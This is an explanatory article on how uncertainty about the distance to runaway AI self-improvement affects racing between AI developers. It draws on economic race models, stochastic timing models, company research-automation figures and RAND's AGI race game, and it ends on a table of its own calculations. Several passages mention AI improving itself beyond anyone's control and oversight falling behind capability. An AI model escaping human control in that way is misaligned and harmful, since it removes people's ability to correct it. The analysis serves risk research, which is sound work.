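# Does uncertainty about how near runaway AI self-improvement is speed up or slow down the race to it?

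## The question and a simple race to start from

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Competing AI companies now hand part of their research to their own systems. None of them knows how close it is to the point where the process would continue without further human help.

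Economists have studied similar races since the late 1970s, mostly races for patents. In some of their models, not knowing how far away the goal is makes rivals speed up, and in others it makes them slow down. Which is true of AI affects what would happen if someone published a reliable measurement of how far the research still has to go. Suppose the figure matched what everyone had guessed on average. Publishing it would slow the race if uncertainty had been speeding it up, but could speed up the race if uncertainty had been holding it back.

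### Recursive self-improvement and the threshold

Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it to everything from people doing almost all of the work to machines doing all of it, and to gains that fizzle out as well as gains that explode. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the existing definitions so inconsistent that they turned to a narrower event they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. This report calls that event the threshold.

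Their condition for it takes only a little mathematics. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to train a system to a given level. (The training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on its original training measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.) Better algorithms affect the search for still better ones by two routes. Researchers build on earlier ideas, or find that the easy ones have gone. Better algorithms also yield more capable AI systems, which then help with the search. Cunningham and colleagues express the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by one percent, and the threshold condition is:

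(direct effect of efficiency on new improvements) + (effect of capability on new improvements × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

If the sum is below one, growth slows down. At exactly one, growth is exponential, and above one the growth rate keeps rising. Full automation of research does not guarantee a sum above one, because ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them. A sum above one also need not last, because AI may speed up one part of model training until another part, which it cannot help with, limits overall progress.

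In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues put the industry below the threshold in September 2026. Reaching it would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Engineers' reports suggest the increase has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure seems to be rising. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate is based on limited data.

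None of this requires capability to become infinite on some date. Ord shows that such a singularity needs the time for each trip round the feedback loop to shrink towards zero, which he thinks is highly unlikely. Growth can still be faster than any exponential if that doesn't happen.

### Why second place may be costly

A race is only worth running hard if coming second is much worse than coming first. Ord gives a reason to expect this in AI, since recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Suppose two developers are on the same path, one six months behind the other. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader's level stays about 1.4 times its rival's. If it doubles every month, the six-month lead is worth six doublings, so the leader's level is 64 times its rival's.

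A weakness of the argument is that fast growth probably stops. Ord himself expects an explosive period to end when the feedback loop cannot get any shorter. If capability then levels off, the follower could reach the same plateau half a year later, and how much it loses by coming second depends on what the leader did in those months. Race models do not settle this, because they assume a prize for the winner and a smaller one, or none, for the loser. The gap between the two prizes matters a good deal.

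### What a race model is

In a stochastic race model, two or more developers choose how much effort to put into a decisive discovery. More effort raises a developer's chance of success per year but doesn't guarantee success by any date, so the developer that works hardest can still lose. Each developer picks the effort that is best for it given what its rivals do. An equilibrium is a set of efforts that no developer would change on its own.

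The first of these models came from the economics of patents. In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each firm pays a lump sum at the start, which fixes its yearly chance of success. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reformulation under the same title, had firms pay for their effort for as long as the race lasted. Reinganum's *A Dynamic Game of R and D* (1982) then let firms change their effort over time.

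### Two opposed predictions

Uncertainty might make rivals push harder. If any improvement could be the one that sets off runaway self-improvement, a developer that fears getting little for coming second has to act as though the end of the race were close. Chance can also keep the follower in the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, studies a race that is profitable for one firm but not for two if both stay to the end. When the odds depend only on experience and both firms can see who has more, a firm that is even slightly behind drops out. It might still have won by luck, but it can never become the favourite. If the firms must first make a preliminary discovery, which either might reach first by luck, the follower may stay in.

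The opposite prediction is that uncertainty slows the race. When luck decides much of the outcome, working harder improves the odds of winning by less, so a developer that weighs effort against its benefit will work less hard. It also has less reason to cut corners on safety, since the days saved would seldom change who wins. A developer that is unsure whether the threshold can be reached at all has more reason to doubt it after each year of work without success, and may eventually ease off or stop.

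### Being near and being unsure how near

Both predictions are about the spread of a developer's beliefs, which is easy to confuse with nearness. Nearness is how much progress or time the developer believes remains before the threshold. Spread is a widening of those beliefs that leaves their average unchanged. If a developer was sure that ten steps remained and now thinks that five or fifteen are equally likely, its belief has spread. If it now thinks that any number from one to ten is equally likely, its belief has spread but the average has also fallen by almost half. A later burst of effort would then not be evidence about the effect of uncertainty, because the developer also believes the threshold is nearer.

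People often mix uncertainty with nearness when they talk about AI. "It could happen next year" usually implies both that the timing is very uncertain and that the average estimate is soon. A fair test has to compare two races with the same average nearness but different amounts of uncertainty.

Nearness can be measured by the average number of steps, the average chance of success per year, or the average wait in years. If uncertainty rises while one of these averages stays fixed, the others change. For example, a steady 10 percent chance of success each year means an average wait of ten years. If the chance is instead equally likely to be 2 percent or 18 percent, it still averages 10 percent, but the average wait rises to almost 28 years, because the slow case takes 50 years on average and the fast one about five and a half. So the claim that uncertainty has gone up "with nearness unchanged"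 is ambiguous unless it is clear which average was held fixed.

### What a developer may not know

A developer in this position can be uncertain about at least four things, but a race model usually includes only one or two of these uncertainties.

- The distance left. Even a developer that knew the laws of AI progress exactly might not know the date. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modelled a feedback loop in which improvements arrive at random, more often as capability grows. Randomness left the condition for an explosion unchanged and turned its single date into a whole range of dates.
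- The discovery rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a given effort produces the decisive discovery. Economists call it the hazard rate. The early models took it as known. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) credits the economist Choi with the first race in which firms do not know it, so that a rival's early success brings some good news too: the problem must be easier than it looked. The rate may also be zero. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, have two firms share a belief about whether an innovative method is any good.
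- The rival's position. Firms may learn of each other's research effort only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues found that such a delay lets a follower catch up before the leader can respond, which keeps both in the race. As the delay shrinks to nothing, the follower goes back to dropping out.
- Whether crossing is safe. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, two firms push a technology forward while each advance risks a disaster that ends the payoffs of both, as if it lay at some unknown level of the technology. Their starkest example is an AI that rapidly improves itself beyond anyone's control.

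Uncertainty about one of these does not imply uncertainty about another, and there is no reason to expect them all to affect effort in the same direction. The race below varies only the discovery rate.

### A race without memory

In a memoryless race, past effort does not change the chance of success now, so a developer that has failed for ten years has the same chance as when it began. This assumption builds in uncertainty about the distance to success, though it sounds like a strange picture of research. Reinganum points out that the same mathematics describes someone with an extremely vague idea of where success lies, for whom each further bit of knowledge is as likely as any other to be the one that brings it. Both developers do know how fast discoveries tend to come.

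The example and its numbers are this reference's own calculation, not a forecast. The set-up is close to Lee and Wilde's model as *On the Trail of Lost Pennies* (2022) restates it, with effort setting the rate of discovery and spending continuing until somebody wins. Two equal developers each choose an effort x.

- Effort costs x²/2 per year, so doubling it quadruples the bill.
- Success arrives at a rate of kx per year, where k is the discovery rate for one unit of effort.
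- The first to succeed receives a prize V = 10, and the other receives nothing. An effort of 1 costs 0.5 a year, which makes the prize worth twenty years of work at that pace.
- The discount rate is r = 0.05: a payoff loses about 5 percent of its present value for each year that it lies in the future.

Write W for the value of still being in the race, and y for the rival's effort. A year's interest on W has to equal what a year in the race brings in on average:

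rW = kx(V − W) − kyW − x²/2

On the right, kx(V − W) is the chance of winning times the gain from exchanging a place in the race for the prize. The next term, kyW, is the rival's chance of winning times the loss of that place, and x²/2 is the cost of effort. The developer raises its effort until one more unit costs as much as it gains, which happens at x = k(V − W). The developers are equal, so y = x, and eliminating W leaves one equation for the equilibrium effort:

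1.5kx² + (r − k²V)x − kVr = 0

The two terms containing r come from the interest on W. The term k²Vx comes from losing the prize when the rival finishes first, and 1.5kx² combines everything proportional to the square of effort, including the cost of effort. The equation has one positive solution. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) sets out a more general race, which reduces to this one when past effort has no effect, the cost of effort is half its square, and the loser gets nothing.

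| Discovery rate k | Effort of each developer | Effort of one developer with no rival | Average years until one of the two rivals succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 129 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 6.5 |
| 0.18 | 1.28 | 0.76 | 2.2 |

In this race, developers put in more effort when success is nearer. Between the slowest case and the fastest, the discovery rate rises ninefold and effort rises more than sixfold. Reinganum proved that in her own model, too, a higher discovery rate means more effort at every date when imitators get nothing. A competitor raises a developer's effort by about two thirds at k = 0.18, but makes almost no difference at k = 0.02, because neither is likely to succeed soon enough for the other to care.

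Now suppose that the rate k still averages 0.10 but is either 0.02 or 0.18, with even odds, and that both developers learn which before they begin. Their effort is then 0.19 or 1.28, which averages 0.73, compared with 0.77 if both had known that k was 0.10. The spread slows the race by about 4 percent, which is tiny compared with the effect of nearness.

This is because effort rises almost linearly with the discovery rate, k. It increases by 0.57 as k goes from 0.02 to 0.10 and by 0.51 as k goes from 0.10 to 0.18. Spreading k around the same average changes average effort only if the relationship is curved. In this race, effort always lies between two thirds of kV and kV, whatever the discount rate, so such a spread can't lower average effort by more than a third.

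Holding the average wait fixed gives a very different answer. One developer working at an effort of 1 waits 1/k years on average, which is ten years when k is 0.10. If the wait is instead two or eighteen years with even odds, and both developers again learn which at the start, the average is still ten years. But the discovery rates for those waits are 0.50 and 0.056, which average 0.28, nearly three times the original rate. Effort is 3.37 in the fast case and 0.47 in the slow one, for an average of 1.92, two and a half times the effort under certainty. So two people could agree on every number in this race and disagree about whether uncertainty speeds it up only because one holds the average yearly chance fixed and the other holds the average wait fixed.

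The result also depends on the loser getting nothing. If second place is worth 5, half the prize, effort at k = 0.10 falls from 0.77 to 0.58, which is less than the 0.62 a developer would choose with no rival. In Reinganum's model, too, a larger payoff for the imitator reduces effort, and once imitation is profitable, adding rivals may also reduce it. If second place in AI is worth something, the race should be slower, even before considering uncertainty.

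Later models keep most of this set-up but get different results by changing one assumption. Doraszelski lets past effort raise the chance of success, and the firms no longer put in equal, steady effort as they do in the memoryless race. A firm tends to ease off as its own stock of knowledge grows, and the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Other models place the threshold several random steps away, so that each step has its own value, or vary how much luck decides the outcome. The assumption that least fits AI companies is probably that both developers learn k before they start. Without it, they have to judge the discovery rate from their own failures while they are still deciding how hard to work.

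## Why developers cannot tell how near the threshold is

A developer might try to judge how near the threshold is by watching its own progress. If the time between improvements keeps shrinking, each improvement may already be speeding up the next. But Li and colleagues found in October 2026 that even a hypothetical observer who knows far more than any AI company could not put a firm date on a runaway from such evidence.

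### The smooth version and its single date

Leave chance out at first. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research, so that the research workforce grows in proportion to A. Two numbers describe the feedback. The first, λ, measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research, and the second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Then

growth of A per month = c × A^(1 + ε), where ε = λ − β

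and c is a constant that sets the pace. If λ equals β, growth is exponential. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. The condition for a runaway is therefore that the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues' condition comes to the same thing when machines do all the research: the direct effect of efficiency is 1 − β, the effect through more capable AI is λ, and the two add up to more than one when λ exceeds β.

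Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a Cambridge working paper by Chan and others, which gives ε = 0.39. They start from a growth rate of 15.4 percent a month, which would double A in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. They then divide one by the product of ε and that growth rate, which puts the date 16.65 months away.

There is reason to doubt such a precise date. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this shape to two millennia of world population data and concluded that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Chan and his co-authors treat the infinity as the point where the equation stops describing anything real. A developer in this model has also already crossed the threshold, because its progress accelerates with no extra people or hardware, and the date marks when that acceleration would become extreme.

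### What chance changes

In the random version, A stays constant until an improvement arrives, then jumps. The wait and the size of the jump are both random, and the chance of an improvement per month rises in proportion to A^ε. If each improvement doubles A, the first wait averages 4.5 months. Doubling A makes improvements arrive about 1.3 times as often, so the second wait averages 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. Infinitely many such waits add up to only 19 months on average. If ε were zero, every wait would average 4.5 months and the total would have no limit.

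This is why randomness does not change the condition for a runaway. The waits add up to a finite time if r is above 1, however bad the luck, but not if r is 1 or less. Luck still changes the total, by an amount that depends on the size of the improvements.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average months to the runaway | Range covering 90 percent of cases, in months | Chance of a runaway within a year |
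|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost none |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

The date is even harder to predict when improvements vary in size. Li and colleagues show that if the sizes follow a Lomax distribution, in which most improvements are small and a few are very large, the time to the runaway follows a Gamma distribution exactly. A Gamma distribution also describes the wait for a given number of random events that arrive at a steady rate. In their example, half of the improvements raise A by no more than about a third, and one in five at least doubles it. The time to the runaway then has the same distribution as the wait for the seventh of these random events. With their numbers, the average is about 19 months, with a 90 percent range of roughly 9 to 33 months.

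All four rows of the table have the same starting pace and the same strength of feedback. Two developers could agree on both and still disagree about the chance of a runaway within a year, with one thinking it negligible and the other one in five, because they assume improvements of different sizes. Nobody has measured the size of an improvement in this sense. Progress is lumpier in the lower rows, which makes both very early and very late dates more likely. It also lengthens the average wait, so the rows differ in their average as well as their spread.

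### A margin of error that stays in proportion

In this model, forecasts become more precise in calendar time as the threshold approaches, but not relative to the time remaining. After each improvement, the process starts again with the same probabilities but runs faster, so the remaining time always has the same distribution when measured in current doubling times. For improvements that double A, the average remaining time is 4.2 doubling times, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1. That range is 10 to 32 months when a doubling takes 4.5 months, and about two to seven months when it takes one month. In both cases, the late end is more than three times the early end.

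The observer in this calculation knows λ, β and every other constant. The uncertainty comes entirely from waits that have not happened yet, and no amount of study removes it. (For improvements of varying size, Li and colleagues establish the result only for the moments at which an improvement has just arrived.)

This affects anyone who needs time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes twelve months to put in place and must have a 95 percent chance of being ready before the runaway. Work on it must begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The example starts at 4.5 months, so a safeguard begun then would have less than a 95 percent chance of being ready in time.

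Chan and his co-authors cite an estimate of r with a 90 percent interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues chose a probability distribution for r to match it, which gives a 74 percent chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, a runaway is certain to come, and the median wait in the smooth version is about 17 months. But there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 produce extremely long waits.

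A developer with beliefs like these has no average waiting time, so a fair test of uncertainty would have to hold a different average fixed, such as the average chance of success per year.

### Noticing that the threshold has passed

Li and colleagues designed a test to see how soon a developer could recognise a runaway once it had begun. The test favours the observer, who sees every improvement as it arrives and knows their initial rate. There are only two possible explanations, that improvements continue at the same average rate or that the rate rises by a known percentage with each one. The observer waits for a set number of improvements and then decides between them, accepting a 5 percent chance of error in either direction.

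The evidence is weak at first, because the early waits look almost the same under both explanations. It then builds up with roughly the cube of the number of improvements. A rise one eighth as large per improvement takes only about four times as many improvements to detect. How much time that leaves depends on how lumpy progress is:

- If each improvement adds 1 percent, the observer needs 130 of them. That takes 6.6 months on average and leaves between 9.4 and 10.8 months.
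- If each improvement doubles A, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave between four weeks and three months.
- If each improvement is tenfold, the observer needs five. They take 25 months and leave between two and 19 days.

An actual company would do worse. If it did not know the starting rate, it would need to see about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect the acceleration, though Li and colleagues have not proved this figure. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number of observations would reliably reveal it. Companies also have to guess which of their experiments, manuscripts and model releases count as improvements.

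Li and colleagues say their numbers are illustrations of the theorems, not forecasts of AI development. Their model assumes that feedback never weakens and that improvements help with research at once, and it leaves out shortages of computing power and data. In the smooth version, any fixed delay before improvements help with research keeps A from becoming infinite, which agrees with Ord's point about the feedback loop. But with a three-month delay, the logarithm of A still doubles about every six months.

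Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing how much an improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. When the ratio of the first to the second is above one, small gains amplify themselves, but if it is only just above one, they do so too slowly to stand out from ordinary progress. A company with a large budget can also advance very fast while the ratio is below one. The speed of progress therefore doesn't show whether a runaway is under way.

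Burtsev adds that rival companies copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff, so improvements made by one also help the rest. Several developers could therefore each be below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it, and a company might miss this even if it measured its own research perfectly.

### What the companies have measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. The index uses a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August it led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated closely on more than 90 percent, and was not fully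 autonomous in any of the work measured.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic produced these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator then assigned the levels. Any bias in how Claude judges its own work would therefore affect the result, and outsiders cannot repeat the assessment without the records. Anthropic calls the index a prototype.

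Even an accurate index would measure who does the work, but the threshold depends on how much faster the work goes. If the 26 percent were a share of working time and that time fell to nothing, research would speed up by only about a third unless the rest also became faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. The steep rise since February may also be partly due to the scale, since one modest improvement could move many similar tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at once. Anthropic did not specify how close its systems were to improving themselves without people, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*.

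In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' running time for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

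However, running time does not measure output. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Similarly, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but falls well short in choosing goals. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its usage figures, and none of these figures gives a value for r.

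Outside scrutiny has been limited and not very reassuring. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged its conclusion poorly supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing of the questions, and its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The same doubt about calibration applies to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the industry is still below the threshold, which depends on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

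### Estimates without an agreed yardstick

GovAI researcher Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to avoid self-reports by working from past trends. Tadepalli points out that AI companies publish different statistics and have no common measure of research automation, and that nobody knows whether the published numbers are the ones that matter.

In his model, a runaway happens only if AI becomes able to do a growing share of research tasks and also does more work with each unit of computing power. Greater efficiency alone is not enough, because the tasks that still need people eventually hold up the rest. If AI gains new abilities without becoming more efficient, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

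Tadepalli estimates a return for each requirement. The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The capability return is the same measure for the limit that human-only tasks place on research. Both must exceed one for a runaway. He estimates the capability return at 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and the efficiency return at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, 49 percent of the draws led to a runaway.

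That figure leaves out possible shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it is not an overall probability. It is compatible with the work of Cunningham and colleagues, who ask whether the feedback is strong enough today, while Tadepalli asks where the trends would eventually lead. The industry could be below the threshold now and on course to cross it.

The simulation is more useful for showing which measurement is missing. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. A runaway never happened in the fifth of simulation runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85 percent of the runs in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

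### Fast and slow forecasters

Experts also disagree widely about how near the threshold is. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement. Academics more often thought it needed conceptual breakthroughs, whose timing is hard to predict. OpenAI's current target of an automated researcher working under human supervision by March 2028 fits the first view, which implies faster progress.

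It is hard to say which group is better placed to judge. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. They added that firm believers tend to leave academia for these companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies have investors to impress. One PhD student noted that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion in academia can bring ridicule. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random. Opinions may have shifted in the year since.

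Several interviewees suggested tracking the length of task that AI can complete. One expected to be able to predict the date when systems would reach 40 hours, perhaps after five more doublings. METR later found that a model called Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, but that was already near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. Another interviewee thought milestones were a problem in general, because the more precisely one is defined, the less it has to do with the runaway self-improvement that people worry about.

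Much of the disagreement could persist even if everyone accepted the same data. The beliefs about r that give a median wait of 17 months also imply a one-in-four chance that no runaway happens. Forecasters who expect a runaway soon and those who expect it late or never may be emphasizing different parts of the same distribution.

### What waiting would reveal

Of the four things a developer may not know, the discovery rate is the one they can learn most about by waiting. Each year of research, including its failures, adds evidence of how much a given effort achieves. Better records of efficiency progress would help them learn it sooner. But the rate can change as ideas get harder to find, so a good estimate of last year's rate may be wrong for this year.

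As a developer approaches runaway self-improvement, the margin of error in its estimate of the time left shrinks in months but not as a proportion of that time, at least in Li and colleagues' model. A developer quite close to the threshold would still not know whether it had two months or seven.

A rival's position does not become clearer with time unless the rival reveals it. Half of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves. Companies that published more would also need to use the same measures. Nobody can tell which company is ahead by comparing the share of tasks led by Claude with a count of OpenAI's agent-workdays. Such figures also go out of date quickly, since one of them can rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

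None of these measurements shows whether crossing the threshold is safe. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Extra time helps only if people use it to improve their control over AI, and it may not help even then. In one example from Li and colleagues, a developer moves a growing share of its automated researchers from capability work to oversight until the runaway turns into ordinary exponential growth, but oversight still keeps falling further behind capability.

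## A game in which every round may be the last

A developer that doesn't know when the threshold will come might still have a view on how likely it is to come in any given month. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research institute, presents a game built on that idea. Two countries, such as the United States and China, are trying to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most tasks. AGI has the same chance of arriving in every round, and the game ends when it arrives. AGI is different from the threshold, but its arrival in this game, like the threshold's in a race to self-improvement, separates winner from loser at a moment nobody can predict.

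Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. The accelerated pace takes resources away from reducing risk. Racing intensity here means how much safety a country gives up for speed.

### A single round

Suppose first that there is only one round and AGI is certain to arrive in it. Four letters describe the outcome:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country.
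- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, for example because nobody can control the resulting AI.

The table gives one country's expected payoff. The numbers are this reference's own, with A = 30, B = 10 and x = 0.3.

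| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 20 | 20 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 23 | 17 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 15 | 9 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 19 | 13 |

Write g for what a country gains by accelerating while its rival stays at baseline:

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

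The first part is the improvement in its chance of winning times the gap between the two prizes. The second is the shared cost.

If c is 1, g is 3 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the rival does, so both end up with 19 instead of the 20 they would have had if both had held back. If c is 7, g is −3 and the game is a coordination game. Neither country wants to accelerate if the other holds back, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, but a much worse one, so each country needs to be confident that the other will hold back.

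Several writers think AI is closer to the second case. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", because the assumptions that make winning attractive also make the race extremely dangerous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster is enough to make a mutual pause an equilibrium.

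Mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium in RAND's single round because the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once its rival has accelerated, a country gains no safety by holding back. The equal shared cost is a strong assumption. In the example above, if the second country's acceleration added more than 4 to the shared cost, that country would do better to stay at baseline and accept the worse odds.

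### What happens before AGI arrives

In the game with many rounds, each country also receives a payoff from ordinary AI progress in every round that passes without AGI. This payoff is C for each if both stay at baseline and D for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives F and its rival receives E.

In the simplest version, each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. Its total expected payoff is its AGI payoff from the table plus its interim payoff multiplied by the expected number of rounds before arrival. If AGI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in each round, an average of four rounds pass without it (0.8 divided by 0.2). Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

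g < (C − F) × (expected rounds before arrival)

The left side is what a country gains if it has already accelerated when AGI arrives, and the right side is what it loses by accelerating before then.

Suppose g is 3 and C − F is 0.5, so a country that accelerates loses half a point per round. Those losses outweigh the final gain only if more than six rounds pass on average, which requires the chance of AGI arriving in each round to be below one in seven. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected losses are only 2, and the countries race. In this game, a nearer AGI makes restraint harder to sustain because countries have less time to benefit from it.

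The effect reverses if accelerating brings a gain in each round before AGI arrives but a net loss when it arrives. If g is −3 and C − F is −0.5, accelerating now earns an extra half point per round and loses 3 points on arrival. If AGI is on average fewer than six rounds away, the final loss is larger than the earlier gains, and restraint can hold. If AGI is further off, the earlier gains outweigh the loss and restraint breaks down. Abraham and colleagues list a low chance of arrival among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but in this version of the game that is true only if C exceeds F.

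| | Holding back pays before AGI (C > F) | Speed pays before AGI (C < F) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating gains on arrival (g > 0) | Restraint can hold only if AGI is distant | Restraint never holds |
| Accelerating loses on arrival (g < 0) | Restraint can always hold | Restraint can hold only if AGI is near |

A nearer AGI also tends to make restraint harder to sustain when countries can respond to each other. In a "grim trigger" agreement, both stay at baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. With g still at 3 and the arrival chance still at 20 percent, setting C = 2, D = 1 and F = 2.5 makes accelerating advantageous before AGI as well as on arrival. A country that could accelerate for the whole game without a response would expect 33, compared with 28 for mutual restraint. Under the agreement, its rival responds after one round, which lowers its expected payoff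 to 25 and makes restraint possible where the table rules it out.

The agreement in this example works only if the arrival chance is below 40 percent. Above that, AGI is too likely to arrive before the punishment has reduced the defector's payoff much. The interim comparison between C and D matters most here, because it shows whether the countries earn more by holding back together than by racing together. If they do, restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is distant, even if C is less than F.

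The threat also depends on each country noticing when the other accelerates, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress verification. Repetition doesn't always help. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND analysis, Root (2026) starts with a single round that leads to mutual sabotage and finds that repeated play makes the competition worse.

### Does speed pay in the meantime?

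The sign of C − F is an empirical question, and there are reasons to expect either sign. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a company's computing power among research, safety and customers, so any increase in research must come from one of the other two. The companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), cites Anthropic's statements that it uses a single pool of computing power for all its work and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. A company in that position loses sales immediately when it moves chips from customers to research, which suggests that C > F.

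But faster research produces better products, which can take customers from a rival. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and that development has no direct cost. Under these assumptions, developing faster raises a company's profit until a disaster happens, which corresponds to C < F.

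Whether speeding up is worthwhile could depend on where the extra resources come from. RAND's accelerating country takes them from risk reduction, so it need not lose customers. In Gan's illustrative scenario, however, safety receives only 5 percent of computing power and customers receive 45 percent, so a company could not accelerate much without cutting into sales. Accidents could also make speed unprofitable. Abraham and colleagues mention that small ones might provoke a public backlash that stalls development.

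A government that cares about military strength might see an interim benefit in speed even while its companies lose money. The delay between spending and earning also matters. In RAND's game, each round's interim payoff depends only on that round's choices, whereas an AI company may give up sales for a year to have a better product afterwards.

### When the arrival chance is unknown

In RAND's game, both countries know the chance that AGI will arrive in each round. The extension below is this report's own calculation and assumes they don't know it. Each country commits to a pace at the start, believing that the arrival chance is the same in every round and equally likely to be either of two values. Its expected payoff then depends on the average of the expected number of rounds in the two cases.

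In the table, the arrival chance varies around an average that stays at 20 percent. Restraint can hold in the third column if the figure is above 3, and in the fourth if it is above −3.

| Arrival chance per round | Expected rounds before arrival | (C − F) × rounds, with g = 3 and C − F = 0.5 | (C − F) × rounds, with g = −3 and C − F = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 20% | 4 | 2.0, race | −2.0, restraint can hold |
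| 10% or 30% | 5.7 | 2.8, race | −2.8, restraint can hold |
| 5% or 35% | 10.4 | 5.2, restraint can hold | −5.2, race |
| 1% or 39% | 50.3 | 25.1, restraint can hold | −25.1, race |

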